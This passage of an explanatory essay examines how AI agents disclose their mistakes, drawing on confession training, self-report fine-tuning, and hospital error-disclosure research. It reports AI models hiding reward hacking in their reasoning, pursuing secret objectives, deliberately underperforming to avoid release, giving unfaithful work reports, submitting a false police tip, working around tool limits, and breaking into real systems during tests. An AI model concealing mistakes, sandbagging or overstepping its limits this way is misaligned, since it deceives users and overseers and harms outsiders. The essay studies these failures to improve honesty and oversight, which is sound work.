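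OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than telling a convincing lie. A false confession has to fit the instructions, the answer and any evidence the grader can see, while an honest one only has to describe what happened. This would also explain why the training worked without reliable labels showing which answers had broken the rules. But a more capable model might find it easier to invent a consistent story, and OpenAI says it still has to test whether the honesty lasts under larger-scale training.

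### What confessions miss

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. ML Safety Newsletter attributes all of them to confusion, but OpenAI's finding does not rule out deliberate concealment in the remaining cases.

Let *n* be the share of its mistakes that an agent notices, and *t* the share of noticed mistakes that it reports. The share of all mistakes that it reports is:

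*n* × *t*

If an agent notices 60 percent of its mistakes (*n*) and reports 95 percent of those (*t*), the user learns of 57 percent. Reporting every mistake it notices would raise this only to 60 percent. Confession training is designed mainly to increase *t*. It might also increase *n*, because the model has to check its answer against each instruction, but OpenAI's figures do not separate the two effects.

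The tests may also make the method look more useful for everyday mistakes than it is. A model that writes false word counts to satisfy a grader has the information it needs to confess. But an agent that copies a price from the wrong row of a spreadsheet may have no sign that anything went wrong, so it could honestly state in its confession that it followed every instruction.

Confessions also don't make the main answer more honest. In the scoring example, an agent that claims success after a failure still earns 1 − *q* points, whatever it confesses to later. OpenAI reports that models admit to bad behavior in confessions even when they hide it in the main answer. The user normally reads the main answer, so unless the company passes on the confession, the user may still believe the folder is safe. OpenAI describes confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosing models, and stresses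 that they reveal bad behavior without preventing it.

The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away the behavior they reveal. If developers penalized a model for a deletion it had confessed to, the model would again have a reason to hide deletions.

### Self-report fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tried a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They gave the model examples to imitate instead of scoring its behavior. They wrote 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects, such as what to call the death of cells from injury or disease. Each question appeared in two short conversations, and the model answered correctly in one and wrongly in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

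In half of the 770 conversations, the honest reply was that the answer had been correct. A model trained only on admissions of error could learn to say it was wrong whenever someone asked.

The researchers then tested whether this honesty carried over to longer and very different tasks. The model worked for a user under secret instructions to pursue a second objective without revealing it. In one task, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns, and the researchers questioned the model afterward.

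| | GPT-4.1 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of hidden objectives (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the hidden objective revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |
| Obeyed the system's instruction when the user's conflicted with it | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to:

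*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 would mean that the model admitted to every hidden objective and never invented one. When the trained model had no hidden objective, it claimed one in at most 1 percent of cases, so it was not just admitting to whatever it was asked about. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when the researchers also gave it an innocent cover story.

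The training made the model more honest about hidden objectives but no less likely to pursue them. It also made the model less obedient to its developer's instructions. This may have contributed to the results, since the model had to disobey an order to keep its objective secret in order to confess. To avoid these side effects, the researchers also tried leaving the original model unchanged and having the trained version answer questions about the original's work. This was less effective, especially at revealing details, but still much better than questioning the original model.

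The honesty carried over only when the training involved the model's own mistakes. When the researchers trained the model to admit errors that were already written into the conversation, without also training it to produce them, it revealed none of the hidden details. It also became much worse at admitting to hidden objectives in two tasks.

The admissions also had to match what the model believed. In another experiment, the researchers used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to say, correctly, that these answers were false contradicted its apparent beliefs and mostly eliminated the wider effect on honesty. Training it to stand by its wrong answers and reject the right ones restored much of that effect. This suggests that developers cannot teach a model to be honest about mistakes it hasn't noticed simply by showing it more examples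 of them, because the model first has to get better at recognizing them.

The results are less directly useful for ordinary users. The model revealed its hidden objective whether or not it had achieved it, and its success rate ranged from 45 to 100 percent, depending on the task. But a user with a missing folder needs to know what the agent actually did. The researchers got the best results by starting with a multiple-choice question, while open questions about the secret objective led to more denials. Someone who asks an agent "Did anything go wrong?" may therefore get a less honest answer than a trained investigator would.

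Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a hidden objective written into a model's instructions may differ from one learned in training, which the model might not be able to describe.

### A penalty that taught a model to say less

Confession training depends on not punishing admissions, and an accident at Google shows what can happen when training does punish them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without really doing the task.

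According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used words related to such shortcuts 61 percent less often in its reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

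Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought its behavior was improving. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

The run was small, and Google did not release the resulting model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the graders could not see the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The comparison makes it more likely that the penalty caused the silence, although two runs could also differ by chance.

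The result concerns written reasoning rather than reports to the user, so it does not directly show how agents disclose mistakes. But the same problem could arise in a final report. If a grader lowers the score whenever an agent mentions a deleted folder, the agent can raise its score by deleting fewer folders or by mentioning fewer deletions, and the second will often be easier.

### How often agents report mistakes unasked

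To find out whether such training helps users, researchers need to measure how often agents report mistakes without being asked:

mistakes that the agent reports unasked / all mistakes that affect the user

Several published figures measure something similar to this rate, but not the rate itself. OpenAI's 4.4 percent applies to confessions that the developer requested. ML Safety Newsletter describes a chart from the same research that separates violations the model admitted in its main answer from those it confessed to afterward. The admissions in the main answer are closer to what a user would see, although a policy violation is not always a mistake that affects the user.

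Li and colleagues' results also depend on someone questioning the model. When questioned without any special training, GPT-4.1 revealed none of the details of its hidden objectives, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40 percent. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied having taken a harmful action when questioned about it. Honesty can therefore vary a great deal between models, though these models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

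Companies also monitor models in use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of clearly dishonest behavior of less than 0.0002 percent of completions, or fewer than 2 in a million. Most completions probably contain no mistake to hide, so the share of mistakes concealed could be much higher. Two lies in a million completions would conceal 2 percent of the mistakes that affected users if there were 100 such mistakes, and half if there were only four. A report that leaves out a deletion might not count as clearly dishonest, and an agent that failed to notice the deletion would not have lied.

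To measure an agent's disclosure rate properly, researchers would have to identify its mistakes without relying on the agent. They could compare a complete record of its actions with the user's instructions, or design tasks in which some step is likely to fail, and then check whether its final report mentions any mistakes they found. They would also have to count reports of mistakes that never happened, since an agent could achieve a perfect disclosure rate by apologizing after every task.

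### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An agent's mistake can also harm someone other than its user. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled out the tip form for a real case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

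The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to the department. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Police officials met with the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

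Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in its report on unintended actions by its models. The report covers four kinds of behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified every government agency involved. It described most of the behavior as a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. According to Fortune, the company is changing its training to make further misbehavior less likely.

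The tip did little damage because the website treated it as spam. A more believable one could have wasted detectives' time or given false hope to a victim's family. The police could not have known that an AI model sent it, but Anthropic had the records of the test.

Training the agent to report mistakes to its user might not have helped the police. The user was effectively Anthropic, which was running the test, so someone there would still have had to read the report, recognize the problem and contact the police. The agent might also not have realized it had made a mistake. Its task was to carry out example tasks on web pages, so it could have taken a submitted form as a success. To report the mistake, it would have had to recognize that the form was real, that the statement was false, and that people outside the test could act on it.

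Anthropic found more serious incidents by searching its records. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff found in August after coming across more transcripts with internet access. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no other cases as serious.

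Two of the first three organizations that Anthropic contacted about break-ins by its AI models said they had not previously detected them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

An agent could notify the affected party itself, but a second unexpected message to the police, from the same source as the false tip, could have caused more confusion. An agent that misjudges what happened could also alarm people for no reason. A prompt report to the company would let a person check the facts before contacting the police. This protects outsiders only if the company looks for such reports and passes them on quickly, even when they are embarrassing.

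## From hospitals to AI agents: the argument premise by premise

The experience of hospitals suggests an argument for training AI agents to report their mistakes. It has five premises:

1. Clinicians and AI models hide mistakes when admitting them brings a penalty.
2. Protecting the admission is not enough. Someone must also detect mistakes, investigate them and repair the harm.
3. A report to the institution does not inform the person affected.
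4. People affected by a mistake want facts, effects, a remedy and prevention more than they want regret.
5. Openness costs an institution less than its managers fear.

If all five are true, companies should train agents to tell users plainly about mistakes that affect them, and should back those reports with checks and repairs. Researchers have published evidence on both hospitals and AI systems for each premise, but the step from one to the other is an inference:

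| Premise | Published evidence on hospitals | Published evidence on AI | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinicians give fear of lawsuits and of losing their jobs as reasons for silence | A Google model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts after a penalty | A penalty would also silence an agent's reports to users |
| 2 | Apology laws do little on their own, while fuller programs have a better record | In games, models' apologies are a poor guide to what they do next | Developers need the equivalent of a full program |
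| 3 | An incident report does not reach the patient | Coding agents leave out problems that they can describe when asked | Companies should pass on what users need to know |
| 4 | Nearly all patients want an explanation and prevention | Users mostly prefer chatbot apologies that explain the error | Users want the same from an agent that damages their work |
| 5 | Claims and costs fell at several hospitals that disclosed errors | Some admissions and corrections preserve trust once users know of an error | Companies can afford to report errors that users would have missed |

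### Premise 1: penalties and silence

Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a mistake it hides successfully, 0.4 points for one it discloses, and −1 for a hidden mistake that the grader catches. If the grader catches a share *p* of hidden mistakes, hiding one earns on average:

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

This is less than 0.4, the reward for disclosing a mistake, only when *p*, the chance of being caught, is above 0.3. If the chance is 10 percent, hiding the mistake earns 0.8, twice the reward for disclosing it. Physicians in *Choosing your words carefully* were likewise less open about errors that the patient was unlikely to notice.

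If the developer increased the penalty to −3, hiding a mistake would earn 1 − 4*p* on average, and disclosure would earn more once *p*, the chance of being caught, exceeded 15 percent. But graders also penalize honest agents by mistake. If the grader wrongly penalizes 20 percent of the agents that did the job properly and said so, an honest report of success earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3), or 0.2 points. A false admission that the grader accepts would earn 0.4. Harsh penalties could therefore teach an agent to admit mistakes it never made.

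This premise is better supported for models than for clinicians. Clinicians also stay silent for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as shame and lack of training, so removing the legal penalty may have little effect on them. Removing a penalty from a model's training could matter more, because in reinforcement learning the reward directly shapes what the model does, while a doctor weighs the risk of a lawsuit against many other pressures. Google's accident is also more direct evidence than clinicians' accounts of their own motives, because a similar run without the penalty showed no such change.

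Models may also learn to leave out mistakes from human writing, in which people often play down their own. An agent might then fail to mention a deletion even if training never penalized it for mentioning one. In that case, removing the penalty would not be enough, and the developer would also have to reward disclosure.

OpenAI's confession training does this with a separate honesty score. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain when honesty should score higher. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. When the model then confesses, even if a false confession would fool its grader half the time, an honest one has the higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time.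 An honest confession should be easy to accept because the grader has to check only one specific admission.

That condition can fail when a mistake is subtle. Suppose a grader would miss an omitted mistake 99 percent of the time, but would misunderstand a correct explanation of the mistake 5 percent of the time. The model would then score slightly better by leaving the mistake out, perhaps while admitting a few trivial ones.

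### Premise 2: protection without repair

An apology law protects some of a doctor's words but does not require the hospital to investigate the error or compensate the patient. Communication-and-resolution programs add those steps, although the New York hospitals did not always offer compensation when substandard care harmed a patient.

A separate honesty reward protects an admission more strongly than an apology law does. Most American apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, while a model can confess everything that went wrong without lowering the score for its main answer. The model is also rewarded for confessing honestly, whereas an apology law gives doctors no reward for speaking. Apology laws can influence only doctors who know about them and trust them, but training can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't know about the reward or trust it.

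The protection may be generous enough to create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences of a mistake. A hospital that admits fault has to pay the patient, but Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that cheats and then confesses gives up nothing.

Confession training does not make cheating more attractive, however. Suppose a fake solution that fools the grader earns 1 point and an honest attempt that fails earns 0.2. An accurate confession adds 0.5 in either case, because a truthful statement that the model followed its instructions also counts as honest. Cheating then earns 1.5 points and the honest attempt earns 0.7, a difference of 0.8, which is the same as without confessions. The confession score does not reinforce the cheating either, because OpenAI keeps it separate from the score for the main answer. Misconduct still goes unpenalized,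 as the critics say, but that was already true whenever the grader missed it. To make cheating less attractive, the developer has to improve the grading of the main answer.

Comparing an agent to a hospital that pays also confuses two roles, since the agent's position is more like the nurse's. At Michigan, the health system settled in its own name, so its staff had less to lose by admitting mistakes and the patient was still compensated. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid penalizing the agent in training for admitting a mistake, and would make the company responsible for the damage. It would fail if the company received admissions of the same fault for months and kept selling the agent unchanged.

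A model that apologizes freely may still not change its behavior. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. They paired copies of the same model and told them how the previous round had supposedly ended. Each copy could then apologize in up to 30 words before choosing its next move.

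When the researchers told models that they had betrayed a cooperative partner, the models differed widely in how often they cooperated after apologizing. GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 99 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 73 percent, and Mistral Large 3 48 percent. If both players had betrayed each other, Mistral cooperated in 49 percent of the trials in which it apologized and 94 percent of those in which it did not. Mistral also apologized for rounds in which it had been the victim. In 30 such trials with no earlier history, both copies apologized every time and then betrayed each other.

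In a second experiment, an apologizing model could also take on some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. After one player betrayed the other, mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini apologized with compensation, but not when Claude or Mistral did. The models chose for themselves whether to apologize or offer compensation, so these results cannot establish what effect an apology has. The game is also very different from an office task. But the results are a good reason for developers to judge an agent by what it does after a mistake, regardless of any apology.

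Developers have better evidence for that than most hospitals do. The insulin investigation depended on an order sheet and the memories of two nurses, while a company can keep a record of every command an agent runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie an agent's status reports to its commands, file changes, and checks of the system's state. It also warns that a report can get details wrong even when the task succeeds, so checking for success is not enough.

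The agent's own account is useful even if the company has such complete records, because someone who searches a long record without guidance can miss the one command that mattered, and an admission shows them where to look. Barak and colleagues claim this advantage for confessions. They also caution that a model may answer honestly about the problems developers ask about but leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

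A confession can also leave out the cause. In one test, a model trained to confess had a reason to do badly on purpose, because it had read that a score above 50 percent would prevent its release. In many of the cases counted as failures to confess, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not clearly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Similarly, a physician may tell a patient about a complication but not about the error behind it, so in both cases someone still has to investigate the cause.

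### Premise 3: who should receive the report

A confession is similar to a hospital's incident report, because it informs the institution but may never reach the person affected.

Agents often have information that users lack. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what a reader can learn from the full record of an agent's work with what the same reader can learn from its reports to the user. An agent may be able to answer detailed questions about a repair it finished, but leave out of its report the failed attempts and workarounds that would have led a supervisor to ask. Even if the report mentions them briefly, it may give too little evidence to answer the supervisor's questions.

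A model's confession could go to several people, who need different things from it. The developer needs all of it, including shortcuts that did no harm, to find faults in the training. A business that uses the agent to serve customers needs to know about recurring mistakes. The user needs to know only about mistakes that change the result or what they should do next. Outsiders such as the Philadelphia police need to hear from the company, after a person has checked the facts.

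Sending confessions to users could bring the penalty back. Companies often train models on users' ratings, and users may give a low rating to an agent that tells them it deleted a folder. The agent would then learn to leave such things out. Developers could avoid this by excluding those ratings from training and scoring the report only on whether it matches the record of the agent's actions. This would work in principle, but nobody has shown that it works in a product with millions of users.

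A second danger is that important reports get lost among trivial ones. Suppose an agent completes 50 tasks a day and reports a slip in 30 of them, but only one slip matters. The user would have to read 30 reports to find it, and would probably stop reading within a week. The health service in Victoria that screened 1,800 incidents a month had staff for the job, which most users lack.

The agent could put serious mistakes at the top of its report and leave the rest in a log, but someone has to decide which mistakes are serious. Families in Victoria objected that the hospital made that decision about its own errors, and an agent that judged its own mistakes would have the same conflict of interest. Users could set some of the rules themselves, for example by asking to hear about every mistake that involves money, cannot be undone, or has reached someone outside the organization, however minor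 the agent considers it.

### Premise 4: facts before regret

Suppose a small business asks an agent to remove duplicate invoices from its records. The agent deletes 200 invoices that are not duplicates, notices, and restores 180 from the previous night's backup. The other 20 were created that day and are still missing. At an average of $500 each, the business could fail to collect $10,000. The agent could report this in three ways:

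| What the owner needs | Silent report | Merely sorry report | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I've removed the duplicates." | "I'm sorry, there was a problem with some invoices." | "I deleted 200 invoices that were not duplicates, because I compared customer names and ignored invoice numbers." |
| The effects | Nothing | Nothing | "I restored 180. Twenty from today are still missing, worth about $10,000." |
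| The remedy | Nothing | Nothing | "I've attached a list of the 20 orders, so you can create the invoices again." |
| Prevention | Nothing | Nothing | "I've stopped deleting files. Comparing invoice numbers would prevent this." |

After the silent report, the owner may learn of the loss only when money fails to arrive, and may never connect it with the agent. After the apology, the owner has reason to worry but doesn't know where to look. With the full report, the owner can replace the invoices the same afternoon. If the agent reported only "I restored 180 invoices from a backup," the statement would be true but even more misleading than the apology, because it would sound like good news.

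The medical evidence supports this premise only modestly, because the health plan members who wanted both an explanation and an apology did not have to choose between them.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a wrong reservation time, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman interested in engineering. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. One kind was a bare "I'm sorry", another explained the error, and a third described how the error might have affected the user.

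People liked explanations best overall and bare apologies least. About half of those who chose an explanation gave the explanation itself as their reason. After the biased career advice, however, people preferred the apology that acknowledged the advice's effect, and after the invented reference they had no clear preference. About 12 percent of those who rejected an explanation thought it made excuses or shifted the blame.

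Every version began with an apology and ended with the same correction, so the study cannot show whether people would give up the apology to get the facts, or how much they valued the correction. In every version, the user in the story had already noticed the error.

A robot experiment seems to contradict the premise. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a robot programmed to fail. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm as if it were holding a piece it had failed to pick up. It then continued silently, apologized because "something might have gone wrong", or named the exact problem and apologized. When it named a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

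People trusted the robot more when it acknowledged a misplaced piece or a failed grip than when it carried on silently. But the vague apology raised trust about as much as the full explanation with a repair, and after the robot froze, its response made no significant difference to trust. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate advantage for the full explanation with a repair.

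The participants were also watching the robot and could see the piece in the wrong place, so the explanation told them little they didn't know. The owner of the missing invoices cannot see what happened and needs details to replace them, which a vague apology would leave out. Specific information probably matters most when the user could not have discovered it alone. Whether people want facts *more* than regret remains uncertain, but regret clearly cannot replace facts when the user has something to fix.

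### Premise 5: the cost of openness

Michigan's liability costs fell after it began to disclose errors, but malpractice data cannot show that an AI company's costs would fall too. The hospitals' costs in those studies were compensation and legal fees. An AI company may lose more from customers who leave, since users can switch to a competitor far more easily than patients can change hospitals mid-treatment. One fault in an agent can also affect thousands of customers, so a single disclosure could lead to thousands of refund demands. And Michigan's savings came with a full program of investigation and compensation offers, which an AI company might not have.

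Experiments on trust are more relevant. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either the same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. People who saw the chatbot correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. This suggests that agents should report their own mistakes.

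An admission usually restores only part of the lost trust. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. Average trust fell from 5.35 out of 7 to 3.19 after the doctor gave bad advice, then rose to 3.88 after it responded to the error. Trust was slightly higher when the doctor blamed its own system (3.99) than when it blamed the user for giving too little information (3.77). When the doctor had a humanlike appearance, blaming the user restored trust just as well.

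The benefit of an explanation may also fade. In Han and Ko's (2025) *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 294 people received three rounds of investment advice from a human or an algorithm. Some received one bad recommendation in the second round, and some of those then received an explanation. Han and Ko report that the explanation helped trust recover, but by the third round trust was almost the same among people who had received one (4.75) and those who hadn't (4.73). Trust was 4.88 among people who had received only good advice.

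None of these three experiments compares an admission with successful concealment, since everyone learned of the error. For an AI company deciding whether to report a mistake that the user has not noticed, that is the comparison that matters. Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Assume that trust stays at 5.35 if the user never discovers the mistake, falls to 3.19 if they do, and is 3.88 if the AI admits it. If *p* is the chance of discovery, concealment leaves average trust at:

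5.35 − 2.16*p*

This is below 3.88 only when *p* is above about 0.68, so on these assumptions an admission preserves more trust only if users would discover more than about two-thirds of hidden mistakes. People would probably react more strongly to a cover-up than to an ordinary error. But even if discovery reduced trust to 1, the lowest possible score, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 34 percent.

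Noticing an AI assistant's errors may not reduce people's trust in it much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. Yet if they received no feedback on who was right, they later trusted the assistant that had made the false claims as much as others trusted a helpful one. They may have been confident enough to keep their own opinion but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, a company could lose little by staying silent about its assistant's errors.

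A company that cared only about keeping users' trust could also give its agent a warmer manner instead of making it more honest. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students invest virtual coins on the advice of what they believed was a chatbot, although a research assistant wrote its messages. It behaved like either a friend or a servant. After losses that the researchers had arranged, students with the friendly version kept their investments steadier.

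Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five for AI. The trust experiments suggest that openness reduces the loss of trust once a user knows about an error, but that a company has little selfish reason to reveal an error the user hasn't noticed. The better reason to reveal it is that the user needs the information. Some loss of trust may be useful, since the owner of the missing invoices should check the agent's work more carefully next time.

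### Responsibility, learning and unnoticed mistakes

An agent cannot take responsibility as a hospital can, because it has no money to compensate anyone and no license to lose. If it says "I take full responsibility," that means little unless the company backs it. Many users seem to recognize this. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked people how much control and responsibility chatbots have for their actions, the average answer was 2.5 out of 7. In about 31 percent of their explanations, people attributed control to the humans behind the AI. The full report on the invoices should therefore tell the owner how to reach someone at the company who can authorize a refund, and it should not promise compensation that the agent has no authority to give.

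Agents may also be unable to keep a promise to do better. The physician who wrote "7U" will probably remember the overdose for years, but an agent may start its next task with no memory of the invoices. It will repeat the mistake unless the company or the user changes something. Users can easily assume that the agent has learned from its mistake. One participant in Sen and Lee's experiment said that the chatbot's correction showed that it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The researchers had planned the correction, and the chatbot had learned nothing. An agent should promise not to repeat a mistake only if it can name the change that will prevent it.

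Training an agent to be honest also does not help it report mistakes it has not noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to check a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 parts were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because a database column was missing. The researchers could not determine why the agent's report was wrong. If the agent had not noticed the missing column, rewarding honesty would not have corrected the report, but running the feature would have revealed the problem.

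Hospitals also struggle with harm that their staff do not recognize, but they cannot repeat an operation to see what went wrong. A company can often rerun an agent's work in a safe copy of the user's files, or have a second agent compare the result with the instructions. If a check finds a mistake weeks later, the company can still tell every affected user, much as hospitals recall patients after discovering an old error.
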